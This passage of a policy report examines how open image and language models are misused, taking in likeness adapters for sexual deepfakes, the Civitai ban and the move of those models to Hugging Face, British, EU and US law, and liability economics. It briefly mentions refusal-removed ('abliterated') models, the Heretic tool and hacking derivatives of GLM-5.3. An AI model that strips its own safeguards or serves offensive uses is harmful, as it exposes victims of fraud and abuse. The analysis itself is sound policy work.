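Checking text takes a modest amount of computing power, and checking images takes more. Creţu and colleagues needed eight high-end processors for nine days to check 34 million pictures with one of the cheaper methods. The most effective method for that dataset would have cost about $23,400 and taken more than 30 years if they had checked the pictures one at a time. Checking billions of pictures would cost at least ten times as much. A company that can afford to train a leading image model can probably afford this too.

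Losing users may be the greater drawback of filtering. Stability AI's customers noticed what version 2.0 could not do, but most of the women and children it might have protected were not customers. A developer therefore has little commercial reason to filter unless the law requires its competitors to filter too.

Those competitors are in several countries, including France and China. If only the American companies filtered, anyone who wanted the missing ability could start from a Chinese model such as Qwen or GLM. Filters must also work in every language in the training data, because a list of English terms will miss a document in Chinese.

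Developers of open video models have voluntarily done little to prevent misuse. Kamachee and colleagues examined the technical reports for ten popular open model families and found that only Alibaba's report on Wan mentioned filtering sexual content, in one sentence. Wan still accounted for 94% of the sexual videos they found on Civitai from these models. That share mainly reflects Wan's popularity, since it also accounted for 91% of the other videos, but the filtering evidently did not stop people from making sexual videos with it. None of the ten developers reported testing what their models could be fine-tuned to do. Some may have published more in languages other than English.

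Wan's dominance means that a single company's decision could affect most of this material. Older unfiltered models would remain available, but Kamachee and colleagues argue that filtering new ones would still be worthwhile. They cite research on piracy in which removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though determined people could still find pirated copies. They add that many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill. This is a good argument for teenagers who would use whichever editor is easiest to find, provided that the easy ones run on filtered models. It is much weaker for members of dark-web forums, who already train adapters and share them with one another.

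## What happened when hosts, payment firms and lawmakers imposed limits

In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people, and it later deleted at least 50,000 of them. By July, users had reuploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face. This is the best-documented case of displacement, in which models or users move elsewhere after one place restricts them. Britain and the European Union have since banned some of the tools themselves, but nobody has yet measured the laws' effects. Nearly all of these limits concern sexual images, so they have barely affected the language models that people use to try out different values.

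### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai deleted the models under pressure from payment processors, which did not want to be associated with non-consensual pornography. 404 Media learned the scale of the deletions from Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, University of Zurich researchers who had collected data from the site. Their spreadsheet listed each deleted model's name, old address and hash, a string calculated from a file's contents that can identify exact copies.

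Uploaders had a short period before Civitai removed their models. Users had already begun organising an archive on Discord, a chat service, and the delay gave them time to copy the files. Some shared a program that moved Civitai models to Hugging Face in batches. In July the Discord channel had hundreds of members, who were still finding and re-uploading deleted models.

The copies on Hugging Face amounted to roughly a tenth of what Civitai had deleted. More may have survived on other sites or private computers. The archivists may also have started with the models that people wanted most, in which case a tenth of the files could account for a much larger share of the use.

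Downloads would be a better measure than files, but no comparable public figures exist from before and after the ban. Hawkins and colleagues' count of downloads from Civitai stops at the end of 2024. Hugging Face could use its internal records to work out how many people found the copies.

Fewer people probably found the likeness models after the ban. The archivists gave the copies names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. Users had to know about a separate website, look up the model there by its name, old address or hash, and follow a link. Before the ban, someone browsing Civitai could come across a likeness model by accident. The ban therefore probably put off casual users more than committed ones.

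Even a large fall in downloads would not prove that people made fewer sexual deepfakes, because image editors that need only one photograph were becoming a substitute for adapters in the same period. Cui, Wu and Zhang found many synthetic sexual images on 4chan in early 2026, but nobody had counted them in the same way before the ban.

The move to Hugging Face also made the remaining models harder for the women they depicted to find. On Civitai, models were almost always named after these women, so a woman could search for her own name and complain. On Hugging Face, she could not find a model by her name unless she knew about the archivists' website.

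The ban covered all models of real people, regardless of the model's purpose. It removed possible satire, such as the models of Vladimir Putin, and would also have covered a model someone made of their own face. Nobody has counted these losses, but they were probably small, because the vast majority of the copies 404 Media found depicted female celebrities. The *Monet* survey showed that sexual image models depicting nobody in particular remained easy to find.

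Payment firms got results quickly. Civitai's ban came 13 months before Britain's offence of supplying nudification tools took effect. But these firms were protecting their reputations, and lawful erotica can embarrass them as much as deepfakes can. They also have influence only over sites that need to take payments, not over hobbyists who give adapters away.

### Hugging Face's record

Hugging Face's content policy forbids sexual content "created without explicit consent" and any sexual content involving minors. In July 2025 it had no explicit rule against models of real people, so a Civitai adapter depicting a real person broke the rules only if it was for sexual use. A name like "Test model" hides that use.

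That month Transformer found dozens of models from other uploaders with file names that described pornographic images of female celebrities. It also found a model, online for almost five months, that sexualised a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. After Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses, the company removed some of the models. It left others up, including a video model whose description mentioned a film released when the actress was 15. The most prolific uploaders kept their accounts.

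Hugging Face spokeswoman Brigitte Tousignant said the company was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and asked people to report any they knew of. She did not answer when asked whether it was looking for such models itself or relying on others to find them. In June 2026, almost a year later, Transformer found the adapters aimed at American politicians.

Hugging Face could have done more, without judging each model by its name, by comparing the hashes in the Zurich spreadsheet with those of its own files. The archivists' website let users search by hash, which suggests that many of the copies were exact. Uploaders could have defeated this check by making a trivial change to each file, but they would have had to change thousands of files and update the links on their own website.

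Senator Margaret Wood Hassan, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face two days after AI Forensics published its July 2026 audit of the company's image-editing Spaces (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). According to her letter, the company had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image editors used, but had said it was not technically possible to filter requests or scan results across the whole platform.

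That may be true of a single filter for every Space, since each one runs code that its creator wrote. But Hugging Face can still test the most popular image editors and suspend those that undress people on request. AI Forensics later built a program that can test most of these editors from outside the company.

Hassan asked how many Spaces the company had identified as capable of making such images, how many it had removed, and how a victim could report a tool. She also asked what review a Space went through before it became public, and gave the company until 20 August to respond. Its answers would supply much of the missing evidence about the effects of moderation.

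The European Commission was also examining the audit, according to *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026). The Commission pointed to the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

Hugging Face has also been inconsistent about hacking models. In October 2026 it removed one version of GLM-5.3 but left up another that may have had the same weights. The removed version's name differed only by the ending "for-offensive-cyber". Stokel-Walker also found other accounts openly advertising models for attacks, including versions of DeepSeek's V4.1. One derivative of GLM-5.3 was "built for offensive cybersecurity", and its makers claimed that in tests it had produced working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record what somebody types).

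If Hugging Face was applying its rule against models designed for malicious code, it should have removed these models too. If it was responding to complaints or publicity, makers can learn little from the removal about what they may publish. A single removal is unlikely to have reduced the supply much, because the site hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July. Legitimate security researchers lost very little, since they could use one of the others.

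Woodward, the cybersecurity expert, accepts that determined criminals can remove a model's safeguards themselves, but he sees a difference between that and offering the finished models to everyone. Heretic has reduced this difference, but downloading a finished model is still easier than making one. 何 describes the underlying dispute as being about whether the open-model community should adopt closed companies' norms or remain more open.

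### Britain's bans on image generators

Since 6 February 2026, it has been an offence in England and Wales to create a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one. SWGfL, an online-safety charity, describes both offences. They would cover a man who makes a fake sexual picture of a former classmate, even if he never shows it to anyone, and someone who posts a request for such a picture on a site like Civitai. Neither offence restricts the models used to make these images.

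The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds offences for making or supplying the tools. Section 99 covers sexual images of adults, and section 72 covers child abuse images.

| | Section 99: intimate images of adults | Section 72: child abuse images |
|---|---|---|
| Acts covered | Making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a generator | The same acts, and possessing a generator |
| Maximum sentence | 3 years | 5 years |
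| Main defences | The person took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent | The person did not know or have cause to suspect what the thing was, or received it unasked and did not keep it for an unreasonable time |
| Hosts | Protected if they did not know what a user had uploaded and remove it promptly once they know | The same |
| In force | Since 29 June 2026 | Not yet in force in late August 2026 |

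The two defences in the section 72 column do not help someone who made the generator, and only a person accused of possession can rely on having received it without asking for it. Both sections also have defences for preventing or investigating crime, for the security services, and for Ofcom's online safety work.

Both sections define a "thing" to include a program, a service and "information in electronic form", which is broad enough to cover a file of weights or a LoRA adapter. The sections also apply to things that only facilitate the creation of images, so it should not matter that an adapter cannot generate images without a larger model.

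Under section 99, a court decides whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that someone had made or supplied the thing for generating intimate images. A maker can't avoid liability just by choosing an innocent name. If an adapter called "Test model" is listed on another website under an actress's name, with sexual sample pictures, the court can take that listing into account. This is a better test than the wording of a model's page, which Hugging Face seems to have relied on when it removed one version of GLM-5.3 and left up another with nearly the same name.

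The section also covers tools for making images with consent. In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026) explain that the proposal is meant to capture all intimate image generators, including AI models, whether or not the images are consensual. A pornographic performer who sells fans an official model of herself would have to rely on the defence that she had taken all reasonable steps.

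That defence is much easier for a website to use than for someone who publishes weights. A website can check a customer's identity, compare an uploaded face with it, and block images of anyone else. A person who posts the performer's adapter for download cannot control how people use it. The law therefore favours closed services over open files, even where both have the same honest purpose.

It is less clear how the offence applies to models that draw erotic pictures of invented people, which leaves makers of lawful erotic models with the most uncertainty. Under the definition that the law firm Mills & Reeve reproduces, an image counts only if it appears to be, or to include, a photograph or film of a person who appears to be an adult in an intimate state. A model that draws cartoons should therefore fall outside the offence. The maker of a photorealistic model used only for imaginary people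 could reasonably argue that its images are not "of a person", but a prosecutor could reply that users routinely combine the model with adapters of real women, as they do with BigLust.

The protection for hosts depends on what they know. A host that receives a specific report loses the protection unless it removes the file promptly. A host that never searches its own site may stay protected, because searching would give it knowledge and therefore duties. The offence could speed up responses to complaints without encouraging hosts to search for files themselves.

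The offence is also harder to enforce against hosts abroad. For acts committed outside the United Kingdom, it applies to British nationals and to organisations formed under British law. Hugging Face has its offices in New York. Prosecutors might argue that offering a download to someone in London is an act in England, but they would have to persuade a court. They can more easily pursue a British uploader, whichever site that person used.

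Police have had little time to use section 99. The Home Office published its guidance for officers, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), only on 15 October. Section 100 of the Act, also in force since June, gives many online services 48 hours to take down an intimate image after the person shown reports it. That could require a host to remove a sexual sample picture from a model's page, but not the model, since it is not an image.

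Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which was not yet in force in the summer of 2026, would deal with the worst material by banning possession of things made or adapted for creating abuse images. The ban would reach an offender who downloads an adapter trained on pictures of Olivia and never shares what he makes with it. The Anderegg ruling has made some such offenders hard to prosecute in the United States. Because the section covers only things made or adapted for this purpose, it puts almost no legitimate model at risk. It also would not cover an adult pornography model that can produce abuse images, unless somebody had adapted it for that use.

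Platforms may respond to such laws by removing more than they have to. The same Act restricts some kinds of pornography, and IBTimes UK's *Sex Workers Blast UK Government's 'Diabolical' New Porn Ban* (2026) reports that platforms removed large amounts of content and tightened their reviews. Sex workers feared that the rules could criminalise consensual material. These restrictions apply to films and pictures, not AI models, but a host that is unsure whether an erotic model counts as an intimate image generator has the same reason to delete it.

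### The European Union's ban

Regulation 2026/1744 amended the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in July 2026. It prohibits AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, and those that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The law firm Cooley notes that the ban does not exempt systems already on the market.

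Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the conditions. For providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, the ban applies in two cases:

1. Making this material is the system's intended purpose.
2. The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design or abilities, users can get it "without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that comes to light.

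The first case covers a website that advertises undressing, while the second can cover a general image editor even if its maker never intended it for sexual images. The seven editors that failed AI Forensics' test did so without modification, and anyone who read the audit could foresee the result. Unless the providers have since added effective safeguards, the editors are strong candidates for the ban.

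The phrase about modification matters most for open models, and the quoted conditions do not define it. Suppose a company publishes an image model that cannot draw naked bodies. If a user must gather hundreds of pictures and train the model on them, that looks like a significant modification, and the company should be safe. If the user can instead load an adapter that somebody else has already trained, which takes a few clicks, the change to the model may be just as large.

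If "significant" refers to the user's effort, almost any popular open image model could fall under the ban once somebody publishes the right adapter. If it refers to the change in the model, the original developer is much safer, and responsibility shifts to whoever combines the model and the adapter into a working service. The second reading seems more sensible, since the first would make developers responsible for every adapter strangers publish. The same question arises over abliteration, which changes a model's weights but takes little effort with Heretic. Recitals 10 to 16 of the regulation's preamble, which Jarovsky recommends for clarification, should guide regulators and courts.

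The ban is also limited to AI systems. According to the preamble of the original 2024 AI Act, models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need other components, such as a user interface, to become systems. A nudification website and a working Space are both systems. A file of weights alone probably is not, and an adapter is even less likely to count, because it cannot produce a picture without another model. British law does not have this gap, because section 99 covers information in electronic form.

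The AI Act exempts many systems released under free and open-source licences, but not those that fall under Article 5, which contains the new ban. Under the Act, placing a system on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even if the supplier charges nothing. Someone who posts an image editor for fun, with no business behind it, may therefore have a better argument that the release was not commercial.

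The ban also covers using a system, but only when the user intends to make the prohibited material. The AI Act calls someone who uses an AI system a "deployer", and its definition excludes personal, non-professional use. National criminal law therefore probably covers the man who makes such a picture of his classmate at home.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A nudification business with an annual turnover of €1 million would therefore face a fine of at most €70,000, which it might recover in a few weeks if it kept operating.

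Nine of the ten most-visited nudification websites were still available in Germany and Italy on the day the EU's ban on AI nudifiers took effect. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026), an Indicator investigation with Benjamin Shultz, reports that the sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, out of more than 38 million worldwide. Their main precaution was to ask users to confirm that they had consent.

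Mantzarlis and Shultz tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture. None rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. At least two sites sent photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, which may have been the original release or a fine-tune.

The test is limited because the woman in the picture did not exist. Nobody's consent was missing, so a site could claim that it would have blocked a real person's photograph. A tick-box can't tell whether a photograph shows a real person, but a site might have other checks that outsiders cannot see. Mantzarlis and Shultz suggest giving regulators full access to how the sites process uploads, or creating a legal way to test them with real photographs that people have donated.

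The check took place on the first day of the ban, so it is better evidence of how operators prepared than of whether the ban will work. Operators had known for months that the ban was coming, yet most of the sites had not blocked users in two of the EU's largest countries. The investigation also found that the sites relied on mainstream companies, including Cloudflare and Google. As with Civitai, those companies may respond to pressure sooner than an anonymous operator does.

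### The American law

The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, regulates the publication of intimate images but not the tools that make them. Under the act, it is a federal crime to publish or threaten to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent, including an image made with AI. Since May 2026, the websites it covers have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies.

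James Strahler's conviction shows that prosecutors can use the Take It Down Act to punish someone after images have spread, but the Act does not prohibit making or hosting a likeness adapter. Under the Act alone, an American host must remove a reported deepfake but can keep offering the adapter that produced it. Transformer pointed out in July 2025, two months after the Act became law, that neither the United States nor Britain had explicitly banned distributing such tools. Britain has since banned distributing tools for making intimate images of adults.

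Removing individual images places no burden on makers of harmless models, but victims have to learn that each image exists and get it taken down. A woman who gets one removed on Monday may face another from the same adapter on Tuesday.

### Rules about purpose and rules about capability

Some of these limits depend on what a model is for, and others on what it can do. Civitai's ban depends on whom the model depicts, while the American law does not depend on the model.

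| Limit | What it depends on | Harmless variants at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Civitai's ban | Whether the model depicts a real person | Satire and models of oneself |
| Hugging Face's rule on malicious code | What the model was designed for | Few, though security tools may be confused with attack tools |
| British offence, images of adults | Purpose, as a reasonable person would judge it | Consensual tools and perhaps photorealistic erotic models |
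| British offence, child abuse images | Purpose | Almost none |
| EU ban, intended purpose | Purpose | Almost none |
| EU ban, foreseeable outcome | Capability, ease of misuse and lack of safeguards | General image editors without good filters |
| Take It Down Act | The published image | None |

Rules based on a model's purpose protect most legitimate variants, but makers can evade them by hiding that purpose. Evasion is harder when the test is what the model's purpose would appear to be to a reasonable person, because investigators can look at sample pictures, advertisements and the places where people share the file. This test works best for likeness adapters, which usually have one obvious use, and badly for language models with their refusals removed, which have many uses.

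Rules based on what a tool can do are harder to evade by relabelling it, and they also cover convenient general image editors, which the evidence suggests are a large part of the problem. The EU's version lets an image editor stay online if it has good safeguards, so people could still restore photographs and change backgrounds. The rules would mainly burden makers of free tools who can't afford reliable filters, and users whose lawful pictures the filters block by mistake.

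This approach works for hosted services because the provider controls the filter. Applying it to downloadable weights would be far more restrictive, since users can switch off a filter on their own computers. Few open image models that can draw naked bodies could comply. The distinction between a model and a system therefore leaves a gap in the law for adapters, but it also keeps a law about deepfakes from banning most open image models.

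None of the British, European or American measures described here restricts language models meant for fraud or hacking, and a rule based on what a model can do would be very hard to write. Even ordinary models will write a convincing scam, so a ban on models that can do so would cover nearly every useful chatbot with downloadable weights, including the ones that communities would retrain with their own values.

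## Making someone pay: taxes, liability and insurance

Making whoever causes harm pay for it seems less restrictive than banning models. It lets people keep variants that are worth more than the damage they do, and it gives victims some compensation. However, the people most to blame are often anonymous and unable to pay. Hosting platforms are easier to charge, but they earn so little from each free model that heavy liability would push them to delete harmless ones too. Charges therefore work best where harmful models are easy to recognise, which is also where bans are easiest to apply.

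### A tax on every variant

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the economist Arthur Pigou argued for taxing activities that harm bystanders. A factory owner who has to pay for the damage done by the factory's smoke will reduce it whenever that is cheaper than paying.

A tax on smoke requires somebody to measure the smoke. When a maker posts a fine-tune, nobody can measure the harm it will do, so the simplest substitute is a flat levy on every variant. An invented example shows the difficulty with this levy. Of 1,000 permissive fine-tunes, 950 are harmless and worth 100 each to their makers. The other 50 are worth 200 each but cause 5,000 each in harm to other people.

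The total harm is 250,000, so a levy that covers it has to be 250 per variant. Nobody will pay 250 to publish a variant worth 100, so the levy acts as a total ban and raises nothing. It stops the harmful variants, but also all 950 harmless ones, which were worth 95,000. If the abusive variants were worth 300 to their makers, the result would be worse, because only those variants would remain. Their makers would pay 12,500 in total and go on causing 250,000 of harm.

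Pigou also favoured subsidies for activities that benefit bystanders. If the discovery argument is right and other people learn from value-changing fine-tunes, the makers of those fine-tunes should receive subsidies, but a flat levy would charge them.

### Why victims can't bargain with makers

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Ronald Coase pointed out that the people involved can sometimes settle the matter themselves. One of his examples was a confectioner whose machinery disturbed the doctor next door. If bargaining cost nothing, the two would reach the arrangement worth more to them jointly, and the law would decide only who paid whom.

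In the invented example, an abusive adapter is worth 200 to its maker and costs the victim 5,000. The adapter would be removed whether the law allowed it or required her consent. If the law allowed it, she could offer the maker 1,000 to delete it, and both would be better off. If the law required her consent, he would pay at most 200 for it, and she would want at least 5,000.

Coase knew that bargaining takes time and money, because people have to find each other, negotiate and check that the other side keeps its word. The classmate may not know that an adapter of her exists, and its maker may be identifiable only by an account name on a foreign website. Paying one maker would not bind anyone who had already downloaded the file, and it would give other people a reason to make another adapter and ask for money. Bargaining can work for a performer who sells an official model of herself, because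 the buyers come to her.

### Makers who can't pay

Charging only the 50 harmful makers would spare everyone else. A maker who stood to gain 200 would stop if certain to pay 5,000. But if courts collect from only 2% of these makers, they pay an average of 100 each, so anyone who stands to gain 200 will carry on. Victims would receive about 5,000 in total for 250,000 of harm.

A court could raise the charge to make up for the makers who escape. A charge above 10,000 would outweigh a gain of 200, and a charge of 250,000 would make the average payment equal to the harm. Few hobbyists have that much money. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to be careful and take part in risky activities too often. Someone with savings of 3,000 and a 2% chance of losing them would lose 60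 on average, however large the award.

Catching more makers would help more. If the charge were 5,000, collecting it from slightly over 4% of makers would deter those who gain 200, provided they could pay. Many real makers of likeness adapters may be easy to deter because they earn almost nothing from their adapters. The threat of prison under laws such as Britain's can also deter makers who have no assets and so would not be deterred by a bill for damages.

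### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi wanted the law to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One way is to charge whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply, even if someone else is more to blame.

| Who would pay | What they could do | Whether victims could collect | Main risk of charging them |
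|---|---|---|---|
| Base developer | Filter sexual content from an image model's training data, but do little about fraud | Usually a known company, though often abroad | It stops publishing weights |
| Fine-tuner | Not make or post abusive variants | Often anonymous, with little money | Makers of harmless variants give up |
| Redistributor | Skip models with an obviously abusive purpose | Often anonymous, with little money | Other accounts take over the copying |
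| Host | Remove recognisable adapters and filter the image editors it runs | A known company | It deletes harmless models to be safe |
| Payment firm | Cut off sites that sell abusive tools | A known company that can pay | It drops lawful erotica too |
| User | Not commit the offence | Sometimes, after an investigation | Little risk to anyone else |

The user chose to do the harm, so the user should pay whenever the victim can find them. The cheapest way to prevent the remaining harm depends on its type. Hosts are well placed to deal with likeness adapters and online image editors. A bank that can delay a suspicious transfer is probably better placed to prevent scams than anyone who handles models. In October 2024, Britain began requiring banks and other payment firms to reimburse many victims who had been tricked into sending money, with the sending and receiving firms sharing the cost.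 Victims don't have to show which model, if any, wrote the messages.

Charging base developers would put the most variety at risk. A company that publishes weights for free would owe money for the harm done with every model derived from its own, but would earn nothing when a community made something good. Its safest response would be to keep the weights private, which would also end the harmless experiments.

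### Hosts as gatekeepers

Reinier Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) examines when the law should penalise a gatekeeper, someone who could have stopped another person's misconduct by refusing to help. It sets four conditions: ordinary penalties fail to deter the wrongdoers, the gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to step in, the gatekeeper can reliably prevent the misconduct even if wrongdoers look for help elsewhere, and it can detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

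Hosts clearly meet the condition about penalties, since many makers are anonymous and therefore hard to penalize. Hosts also have little incentive of their own to prevent harm, because most victims are not their customers. Prevention is less reliable, as the move from Civitai to Hugging Face showed. Many likeness adapters are easy to detect, but checking a language model whose refusals have been removed will not show who means to misuse it.

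In the invented example, suppose the host is liable for the harm and spends 20 checking each variant. It removes 40 of the 50 harmful variants and mistakenly removes 95 harmless ones. This prevents 200,000 of harm and costs 20,000 for the checks and 9,500 in lost harmless variants. The result is good, but it depends on the host being able to tell most harmful variants from harmless ones.

Hosts also have a reason to remove too much. Suppose a variant has a 1% chance of being harmful, with an expected harm of 50 and an expected value to a harmless maker of 99. The variant is worth keeping, but a host that earns 1 from it and would owe 50 on average will delete it.

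One successful liability claim could cost Hugging Face more than it earns from thousands of adapters. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the price at about 86 times the company's revenue, which implies revenue of roughly $150 million. The site hosts more than 3 million models, so that is about $50 per model at most, and much of the revenue probably comes from business customers who have nothing to do with hobbyists' uploads.

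A narrower rule would make the host pay only for files that someone had reported, or that a simple check would have caught, such as an exact copy of an adapter it had already removed. This would give hosts a reason to act on likeness adapters without making them liable for everything people do with language models.

### American immunity for hosts

American law goes much further in protecting hosts. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It also protects a service that removes objectionable material in good faith. A host is therefore largely free to take down an adapter or leave it up without compensating anyone.

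The immunity does not cover federal crimes, so prosecutors could still charge a host that knowingly committed one. It also does not cover intellectual property claims, which may help famous women more than the classmate. Courts disagree about whether this exception includes state laws on the commercial use of a person's likeness.

Makers of fine-tunes have no such protection for their own work, because Section 230 treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as its provider. The immunity also covers users of a service, so someone who reposts an unchanged adapter has a good claim to it, but someone who compresses the file first might count as one of its creators.

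A victim could also argue that her claim concerns a dangerous product rather than publishing. This argument is stronger against a Space, where the model produces the picture on the host's own site. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), Section 230 protects platforms that deliver users' content neutrally but may not protect those whose AI tools transform it or generate something new. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, made a similar distinction in an interview with Fortune (2025). Louis Shaheen, a practising lawyer, reads the law more broadly. According to The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026), he concludes in an article that the immunity also covers AI-generated output, since it originates with users.

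A Space falls between these cases because a user writes the code and Hugging Face makes it available to run. If courts sided with Sharma, the company would have a strong reason to filter image editors, while downloadable files would probably stay protected.

### The European Union's liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products even if they were not careless. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Anyone who suffers the damage can claim, including bystanders who never bought or used the software. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the older rules still apply to earlier ones.

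Most makers of permissive fine-tunes will fall outside the directive. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and posting such software on an open repository does not by itself make it commercial. Someone who shares a LoRA adapter as a hobby is therefore probably exempt. The wording leaves some doubt because a fine-tuner may publish weights without the code and data needed to reproduce them. A comparison published by the European Commission shows that this directive refers to source code, while the AI Act's open-source exemption mentions a model's weights.

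Commercial services are more exposed to liability. If a company builds a nudification website on a hobbyist's free model, the company can be liable for a defect in the model, but the hobbyist cannot. A business that substantially modifies someone else's product and then supplies it counts as the manufacturer of the new version. This rule could cover a firm that sells access to an abliterated model. An online marketplace is liable in only a few situations, such as when it leads consumers to think it is the seller and then fails to identify the real supplier within a month.

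Even against a company, many victims would have no claim. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, but not loss of money or privacy alone. A pensioner who sends her savings to a scammer would get nothing under it. The classmate would need a medically recognised psychological injury. She would also have to show that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect. The website could argue that its tool did what it was designed to do, because a law about faulty products fits deliberate abuse poorly. Victims can still sue under national laws on privacy or wrongful conduct.

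### Whether Nvidia would be able to pay

Shavell's problem would matter less if the host were very rich. On 3 September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised the site would stay open to models from every developer and said Nvidia could help improve its safety and model evaluation.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has not closed. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that the companies still expected to complete it in the first half of 2027 if regulators approved. Stan (2026) reports in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that the US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of an important distribution point for AI. The department's questions are about competition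 and do not address victims of abuse.

Completing the sale of Hugging Face would not automatically give victims a richer defendant, because a parent company does not normally have to pay its subsidiary's debts and Hugging Face is due to remain independent. Section 230 also protects hosts regardless of their wealth. With revenue of about $150 million, Hugging Face could already pay many individual claims, so the main obstacle is that it has no legal duty to pay them.

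Nvidia's ownership could still change what Hugging Face does. Nvidia has more money to spend on screening and a more valuable reputation to protect, which could make it as cautious as the payment firms that pressured Civitai.

### Strict liability and insurance

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has made the best-known proposals for AI liability. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares developing the most advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. People who blast or keep tigers must pay for the harm they cause even if they took reasonable precautions, a rule known as strict liability. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies two gaps in current American law: it usually requires a victim to prove negligence, and it limits punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation.

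Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* is mainly about disasters too large for any company to pay for. Weil would impose punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals the risk of such a disaster, so that developers pay for some of that risk before the disaster happens. According to Harvard College (2026), this framework also included compulsory insurance by 2026, with requirements that increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

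Weil's plan suits an open model like GLM-5.3 better than a likeness adapter, because a very capable hacking model might one day cause damage that its developer couldn't pay for. The harm to the classmate is small enough for a company to compensate. Her problem is proving who made the picture and with which model, which she would have to do even under strict liability. A base developer could also argue that a criminal's deliberate act, not the release of the weights, caused the harm.

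Punitive damages could do more to deter companies that sell abusive tools. If victims succeed in only one case out of 50, multiplying the award by 50 restores the incentive to take care, provided the company can pay. The method fails against hobbyists because, as Shavell explained, liability doesn't deter people who can't pay for the harm they cause.

Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy when defendants can't pay damages, as with car accidents. It would be harder to enforce for uncensored models, which Hartford compares to cars, because downloaded models have no equivalent of number plates or of police who can stop an uninsured driver.

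An insurer must also be able to tell careful customers from careless ones. If it can't distinguish the 50 harmful variants from the other 950, it has to charge everyone at least 250, and the premium drives out the harmless variants just as the levy did. Shavell found that compulsory insurance improves care when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, but can make matters worse when they can't. An insurer could regularly test the filters on a commercial image editor, but it can't observe what strangers do with an adapter after they download it.

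Legal scholars disagree about how much to expect from liability. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that it should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people. In a later post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability handles some cases badly, including how one company's progress affects its rivals' caution. For permissive fine-tunes, van der Merwe and colleagues have the stronger argument. Liability requires a defendant whom the victim can identify and who can pay, and most makers of permissive fine-tunes can't be identified, can't pay, or both.

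### When a limit works better than a price

Even if governments could collect a charge, a fixed limit might work better. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares the two. A charge sets what people pay for each unit of harm, but the regulator doesn't know how much harm they will cause. A limit fixes that amount, but then the regulator doesn't know how much it will cost people to comply.

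Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price over a limit is

Δ = σ²(c − b) / 2c²

Here σ² measures uncertainty about the cost of reducing harm, c is the rate at which each further reduction becomes more expensive, and b is the rate at which each one becomes less valuable. A limit is better than a tax when b is larger than c, because a small error in the amount of harm then does a lot of damage.

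For likeness adapters, the formula favours a price. Each adapter of a different woman does roughly similar harm, so removing the hundredth is worth about as much as removing the first, and b is close to zero. But the formula assumes that someone can collect the price and that the makers' benefit from continuing is worth preserving. The second assumption is a poor one for fake nudes of private individuals. If society gives that benefit no weight, it loses little by prohibiting all such adapters.

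Deleting the last copy of a refusal-removed model could prevent far more harm than deleting all the other near-identical copies. Each further reduction in the number of copies is therefore worth more than the one before, the opposite of what Weitzman assumed. A tax that removed most of the copies would impose nearly all the burden of a ban but provide little of its protection. The sensible choices are to prevent the first release or, once somebody has posted the weights, to leave the copies alone and spend the money on defences such as fixing software vulnerabilities.

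### Harms that should not have a price

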